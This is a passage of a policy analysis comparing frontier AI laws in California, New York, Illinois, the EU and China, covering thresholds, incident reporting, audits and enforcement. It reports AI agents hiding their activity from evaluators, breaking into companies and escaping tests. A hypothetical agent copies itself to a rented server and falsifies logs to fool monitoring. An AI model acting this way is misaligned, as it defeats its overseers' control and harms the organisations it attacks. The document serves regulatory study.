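SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Biden's order used the same threshold, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. Most of SB 53's duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

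A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what it does if so. The framework must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company sets its own thresholds, but breaking its published framework violates state law, so previously voluntary commitments become enforceable. The company can still revise the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

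In California, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. These summaries give the state some information about internal use, which British MPs listed among the gaps in the UK's arrangements.

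California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of a critical incident. A developer can't forbid them to tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An engineer in another role who finds the same evidence has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

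Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The penalties don't apply to smaller developers. A well-funded start-up that has trained a huge model but sells very little must therefore report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't.

### How the definition works

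Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material, and the developer's building, storing, using or releasing of the model would materially contribute to the harm.
2. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count.
3. The harm comes from a single incident.
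4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evades the control of its developer or user; or acts without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Developers must report four types of "critical safety incident", which are listed separately. The first three are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth, the only one that does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

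Three invented incidents show what this wording catches.

In the first case, a gang uses a frontier model to clone voices and write scripts, and over six months cheats 400,000 people out of $5,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold. But the gang ran the scheme itself, and 400,000 separate frauds are hard to describe as a "single incident", a phrase SB 53 doesn't define. A prosecutor might have a stronger case if one unsupervised agent had emptied all the accounts in a weekend.

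The second is a worse version of the break-in by the database-cleaning agent. An agent working alone attacks a payments company and destroys data and equipment worth $1.4 billion. If the risk was foreseeable, this meets the definition, and the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. It would not meet the definition if the damage were $900 million, even if the victim's shares also lost $6 billion in value. The attack would probably also fall outside the definition, whatever it cost, if a human hacker had directed the model at every step. Misuse of a model for hacking generally doesn't count when a person is in charge, although misuse for weapons does.

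In a final hypothetical case, an agent in a company's internal tests copies itself to a rented server and runs there for six days before staff find it. It hurts nobody and runs up a $40,000 cloud bill. The agent has evaded its developer's control, but the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer has nothing to report if the agent simply left through a badly configured network, but may have to report the incident if the agent also falsified its activity logs to fool the monitoring. That duty applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the company is the first to judge.

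| Incident | Harm | Catastrophe under SB 53? | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud wave | $2 billion across 400,000 thefts | No | No |
| Unsupervised cyberattack | $1.4 billion in one incident | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless escape | $40,000 | No | Only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk |

The state could still learn of the escape if the company mentions it in its next summary on internal use or a protected employee reports it to the attorney general.

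The same clause might also apply to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents hid their activity during an evaluation of hacking ability, which wasn't designed to elicit deception, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. A duty to report would then depend on whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI itself, and on how much the episode showed about the chance of a catastrophe. California's legislators described this kind of incident fairly closely ten months before it happened, but a company could still dispute whether it had to report one.

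### What New York gave up and Illinois added

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have handled the harmless escape better. According to the text on CounselStack, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the behaviour gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The behaviour did not have to involve deception. Like SB 1047, that version banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

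Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's. The amendments removed the release ban and the broader incident clause, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now match California's almost word for word, so the three invented incidents would be classified the same way under both laws.

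| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

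All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York has done more to set up an office that can administer its law. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), large developers must register, name their main owners and pay the office's costs, and they face a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449* also lets the office write rules that add reporting requirements, so officials might restore some of what the amendments removed without another vote.

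The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' frameworks. The $55 million is more than five times what Congress directly appropriated for the federal testing centre in 2026, but it is not an annual budget.

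Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds an audit requirement to what California and New York already demand. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and the act has rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act's anonymous reporting channels and monthly updates to whistleblowers go further than New York's law but not California's SB 53, which already contains both, although the law firm lists them as advances on California.

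Lawmakers had planned to start the audits in 2027. After Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the campaign group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency raised concerns, lawmakers delayed the start by a year and clarified who may audit and how to protect company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Auditors check whether a company complies with the act's framework requirements, not whether its model is safe, and a company that promises less will find it easier to keep its promises.

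Few people have ever audited a frontier developer, so a state that wants audits must also consider who will do them. Two bills from California's 2025–26 session addressed this. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required frontier developers to be audited. Certifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, and AB 1405's register might help to expose such leniency. Virginia is studying a similar system of private verifiers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

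### Laws about chatbots, fake images and dismissal

The same states have passed far more laws on specific harms. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, including SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Many of the laws on specific harms let victims sue, while the frontier laws mostly rely on an attorney general for enforcement.

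California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to tell users who might think otherwise that they are talking to a machine, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. In principle, a company that injured 5,000 users this way would owe at least $5 million, five times SB 53's maximum for one violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from companion operators who break that state's rules, and at that rate the total would pass $1 million in 67 days. In October 2026 Hochul signed another chatbot law, intended to protect minors, which takes effect in June 2027.

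Californians can also sue people who make or knowingly distribute sexual deepfakes of them, for up to $250,000 in statutory damages if the defendant acted with malice. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a first attempt to stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire someone. Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has barred employers from using AI that results in discrimination in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Workers there can complain to a state department and then sue.

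New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their frontier laws, according to Wilson Sonsini. California has no express ban, but only its attorney general can seek civil penalties, and only whistleblowers can sue privately, for retaliation. The limits on private lawsuits are partly unavoidable, because nobody has a personal injury to sue over when a company publishes an incomplete framework.

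It is hard to say how often either kind of law has been enforced. Private claims often settle quietly, and some of the best-known cases use older statutes. In 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that make fake nude images, mostly under existing law. Within a year, about ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians. The New York and Illinois frontier laws cannot be enforced until 2027. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish its first annual summary of incidents, in anonymised form, only after 1 January 2027. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

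### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws, and the laws at risk have varied with the method. A ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have applied to state laws on both catastrophic risk and specific harms, but not to general laws that apply equally to other technologies. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order also asked officials to draft a national law, but told them not to propose overriding state protections for children.

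The most prominent target so far has been Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a law on specific harms that dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and xAI sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The suits may not have been the only reason. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.

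Some members of Congress want to limit these state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The following month they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill would not affect general laws, rules for companies that use AI, or protections for minors, so most state laws on chatbots and hiring would probably remain in force.

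Some state politicians accept part of that division. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argues that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). There is a good case for this, because an escaped AI agent wouldn't stay within one state. But Fiefia opposes the three-year override, since "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress overrode the state duties before federal ones were working, developers might for a time have no duty to report incidents to anyone.

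On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the bill a minimum standard. It would preempt weaker state laws but let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Her party had just won majorities in both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective. A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is harder to compare a state that requires audits with one that has better whistleblower rules.

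### Compliance costs and the limits of disclosure

The technology industry's main complaint is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it shows very little about the cost of three laws on frontier models.

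Matt Schruers, who runs the association, makes a better argument, that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. He cites, for example, online safety laws that require companies to verify a user's age but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. That conflict is a real problem, but it comes from laws on specific harms. The main duties in the frontier laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and California and New York use the same definitions. A developer can send every state the report it prepared for the strictest one, though it will still have to make three sets of filings, pay New York's fees and, from 2028, pay for an Illinois auditor.

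Safety advocates make the opposite complaint, that disclosure prevents very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. The incident-reporting deadlines have a similar weakness, since a report that arrives 15 days after a cyberattack can't stop it.

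Supporters can reply that a report may help prevent the next incident, because California's officials can pass it on to federal agencies. Illinois's audits also partly address the complaint about detection. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work. And a company that must publish its test results may hesitate to release a model that did badly. But a company that doesn't mind bad publicity could set lax thresholds, report its results honestly, follow its own framework and still release a model that its own safety staff thought dangerous. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would let the state stop the release.

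## The European Union: one law for specific uses and for systemic risk

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it has a serious and well-founded suspicion of systemic risk, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. A company that refuses, or that withholds information or access, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers come from the AI Act, which also covers specific uses such as hiring software, social scoring and sexual deepfakes. The Act sets separate rules and timetables for systemic risk and for specific uses.

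### Rules for uses and rules for models

The older and larger part of the Act sorts AI by use into four tiers, which National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It classifies other uses as "high-risk", including recruitment, credit scoring, policing and migration, along with AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly need only labels, and most other AI is "minimal risk".

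A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it runs on a frontier model or a much simpler one. A program that performs only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to one format, can be exempt from that category. The exemption never applies to a program that profiles people, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The newer part of the Act regulates models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce risks and report incidents. If the hiring program ran on such a model, the software company would be responsible for how the program treats applicants, and the model's developer would have to check, among other things, whether the model could help someone attack a power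 grid.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has significant effects on the EU, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. Unlike the American state laws, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* range from major accidents and disruption of critical sectors to the spread of false or discriminatory content. It also mentions problems of control, models that copy themselves and models that train other models. Because the legal term covers both loss of control and large-scale biased output, an official who promises to tackle "systemic risk" has not said which of them will get the attention.

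### How general-purpose models entered the law

The draft Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The gap became hard to ignore in 2022. If a company built a hiring tool on someone else's model, the draft put the duties on the company selling the tool, even though that company might know very little about how the model worked. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states proposed extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details for later.

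The European Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of "foundation models", its term for large models trained on broad data, to assess and reduce risks before release, regardless of how customers later used the model. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. They preferred to regulate applications and leave the models to codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

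Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All general-purpose models would carry light duties, the most capable would carry heavier ones, and a code of practice would show companies how to comply. The heavier duties fell on only "a handful of companies" at first, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledged. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and South Korea has since passed a law with a similar division.

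Legislators added the frontier rules to a law about specific uses without removing the original rules. At least while they were writing the law, attention to one kind of risk didn't reduce attention to the other.

### From a computing threshold to a legal duty

A developer must first determine whether its model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

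The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of expecting to meet it, and explain how it made the estimate. Meeting the threshold should rarely surprise a developer, because training such a model takes considerable planning, according to recitals in the Act cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

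The developer can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk despite its size, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The criteria set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* include the number of parameters, the data set, the computation used, test results and the number of users.

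In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. For the second, engineers commonly use a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

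Take two invented models that each train on 15 trillion tokens. One has 100 billion parameters and the other 200 billion:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

The smaller model falls just below the EU's threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply to it. The larger one is above the threshold, so its developer has to notify the Commission, although the model would still be far below California's threshold of 10²⁶. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the EU's threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if its developer used 17 trillion tokens, and a company could avoid the paperwork by stopping training a little early.

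The hardware method should give a similar answer. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would also perform just over 10²⁵ operations in total if they ran at 40% of capacity for 30 days.

### What the threshold misses

The amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported results close to those of the leading American models of the time. By the company's figures, V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold.

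Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run, by giving it more time to reason, better tools or wider permissions. The database-cleaning agent from the first section became dangerous partly because it could reach a supplier's server. Recital 110 lists autonomy and access to tools as factors in systemic risk, but neither changes the number of training operations. The measure can also overstate a model's capability, because an inefficient developer can use 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model.

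The law partly addresses this. *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example when algorithms improve, and the Commission can designate a small but worrying model as posing systemic risk. But someone has to notice the model first, which takes staff.

Still, compute has a big advantage over any test of capability, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers should have to look for dangers, as long as nobody treats a model below it as safe.

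### What companies promised in the Code of Practice

The Act says little about how to assess a systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in most of the detail. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

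The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals as possible sources. This description is much more specific than anything in CAISI's mandate, and a testing team could work from it.

A signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into levels, mostly according to what a model can do. Before releasing a model, the company evaluates it, normally using both its own staff and outside evaluators, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must also protect the model's weights from theft and, before putting the model on the EU market, send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

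The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Unlike SB 53, the Code doesn't require death, injury or deception for a breach to count as a serious incident, so the attack on Hugging Face fits its wording quite easily.

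Companies still set their own risk levels, as in California, but the AI Office sees their reasoning before release and can challenge it.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral did too, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went well beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. It may also have to answer more questions from the AI Office, which can't use the Code to check its work.

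### Later dates for hiring tools, none for frontier models

In July 2026 legislators changed the Act's timetable through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the law.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
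|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate imagery and child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

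The official reasons for the delay are practical, not that the EU had come to care more about rogue models than about biased hiring tools. Legal 500 explains that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, as were some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. This is at least partly true. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Commission published its reference to the first such standard, on quality management, only in the autumn of 2026, after the original deadline had passed.

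The missing standards only partly explain the delay to the high-risk rules. The systemic-risk rules have no such standards either. They rely on a Code that experts drafted in less than a year, and the Commission could have tried something similar for hiring tools. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, found that fears about competitiveness had also slowed the Act. Delaying the high-risk rules relieved far more European businesses than delaying the systemic-risk rules would have, because many European firms build or buy high-risk systems, while the systemic-risk duties mostly concern a few foreign developers.

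Other evidence also counts against a general turn towards advanced AI risk. In 2024, long before agents broke into Hugging Face, legislators set August 2026 as the date for enforcement against model developers. The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for banned uses, while fines for breaching the systemic-risk rules go up to 3%. The Omnibus gave the AI Office more work on specific products by making it solely responsible for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms.

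The clearer change is in which specific harms get priority. Protection against discrimination in hiring will start 16 months late, while the new imagery bans took effect about four months after the Omnibus did. The bans can also apply to a general image tool that lacks adequate safeguards. British ministers made a similar choice in 2025, when they dropped bias as a focus for AISI and added sexual images of children.

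The Omnibus sets fixed dates for the high-risk rules, which will apply even if the standards are not ready. If legislators postponed the rules again once the standards existed, that would be much stronger evidence that protection against discrimination had become a lower priority.

### The AI Office and its small safety unit

The AI Office has about 145 staff, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The researcher Théophile Touzet says about 35 of them work on frontier models, while tportal gives 37 for the responsible unit, A3, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but these are probably the same people the other sources counted, because the New York Times still put the team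 at only about 40 in late September.

About a quarter of the Office therefore works on a risk that a handful of companies create. That is a large share, although national authorities employ other people to enforce the rules on uses. The team is still small compared with Britain's institute, which has more than 100 technical staff but no power to demand anything. A3 has roughly a third as many people, not all of them scientists, to exercise the strongest legal powers over frontier models in any of the jurisdictions described so far.

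Touzet thinks the job needs more than 150 people. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Recruitment is slow, partly because the Commission's fixed pay scales can't compete with salaries at AI companies. A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing the Code. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but no direct background in AI safety.

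Far fewer figures are available for the unit's budget than for its staff. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating models, including for loss of control. It is also building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The scientific panel gives A3 some of the expertise it lacks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, convened the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss the escapes of AI agents. The panel's right to issue alerts may matter more than its advice, because an alert can start the process of designating a model that the compute threshold missed.

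The Commission's work on the two kinds of risk can also involve the same product. It has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, whose analysis Uuk also summarises, sees that law as the main tool for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act as the main tool for risks from the underlying model. She wants the teams enforcing the two laws to link their risk assessments so that one team learns what the other has found.

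### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and companies can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers aren't good enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

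Judged by the number of companies it wrote to, the Commission initially focused on copyright at least as much as on catastrophic risk. But it is easy to check whether a company has published a summary, and one official can send the same letter to 30 companies. Asking a developer whether its tests would catch a deceptive agent takes more thought.

In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specifically how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes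 com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A reporting deadline does little to help in such cases, because it starts only when the company learns of the incident.

The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That question is broader than any single break-in because it concerns whether oversight is keeping up with capability. AISI's directors raised the same concern with the British Prime Minister in the same month.

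Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, fines or recalls under the systemic-risk rules.

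Any case will first have to settle whether the Act applied at all, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The agents escaped during tests, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the escapes showed a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires companies to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use.

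The second argument is stronger for a model already on sale in the EU at the time of the test. For an unreleased model, the Commission would probably have to rely on the first argument, and a court might doubt that a model enters the market by escaping from a laboratory. California avoided much of this problem by covering internal use in its law.

### Too speculative or too weak

Critics who find the systemic track speculative worry that it will crowd out other work, but they don't usually want to abolish it. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, or choose its cases based on headlines. Rights groups had complained in 2025 that the Code's drafters removed large-scale discrimination, which biased hiring software can already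 cause, from the list of risks that every signatory must assess.

Virkkunen told dpa-AFX that industry warnings of human extinction could be part of companies' marketing, and that the risks for now were mainly in cybersecurity. She also warned of graver future risks, such as terrorists obtaining powerful models or people using them to develop biological weapons.

The events of 2026 weaken part of the criticism. When independent experts wrote loss of control into the Code in 2025, they had few real cases to point to. European companies are now among the targets of agents that nobody told to attack them. Those incidents don't show that a catastrophe is likely, but they do show that the Code's drafters chose a risk that companies can already observe and test for. Lazaro Cabrera's warning about resources is harder to answer, since staff who spend the winter reading OpenAI's replies have less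 time for other work. But the copyright requests suggest that the Office hasn't yet devoted all its resources to dramatic risks. In January 2026 the Commission also opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with its Grok tool.

Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, has the opposite complaint. According to Uuk's October newsletter, he said enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like and the Commission's working methods were too slow for the technology. He also thinks the EU has neglected liability, the question of who pays when an AI system causes damage. Other members of the Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the Act.

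In November three research and advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised a more technical objection in an open letter to EU leaders. The most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, including how much compute they used and how their models performed in tests. A developer that reported 9 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 1.8 × 10²⁵ would escape the presumption of systemic risk, and the AI Office would need its own evidence to catch the error. The groups want the Commission to build the capacity to verify such claims and to use its full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market.

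Virkkunen answers the charge of slowness by saying that enforcement always begins with requests for information and can then move to investigations. This is fair for a regulator that had held its powers for only three months, and a rushed case that a court later threw out would set back the whole system. The Commission has also shown that it will punish an American company, having fined Google €890 million under another digital law in July 2026. President Trump has accused the EU of using such laws to target American firms, so a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would strain relations with the United States.

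## China: what guidance says and what binding rules cover

Chinese officials usually step in before an AI product reaches the public, whereas the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model that is already on sale. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. To register, the company mostly has to show that the chatbot won't produce content the state prohibits.

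Official Chinese documents also discuss AI that helps terrorists make weapons, and AI that copies itself and tries to take control from people. Nearly all of those documents are guidance, which companies can legally ignore.

### Four sets of binding measures

The CAC has led the drafting of four main sets of measures, each covering one kind of service. Other ministries, including the police, issue the measures jointly with the CAC and share enforcement.

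| Measures on | In force | Harms named | Filing or assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Addiction, unfair pricing, overworked delivery drivers, fake news, rigged rankings | File the algorithm within ten working days of launch; security assessment |
| Synthetic content ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Fake faces and voices made without consent, fake news | Same filing; security assessment for tools that edit faces and voices |
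| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Subversion and other banned content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright | Security assessment and filing |
| Human-like interaction services | July 2026 | Emotional dependence, risks to users' safety | In the 2025 draft, a security assessment from one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users |

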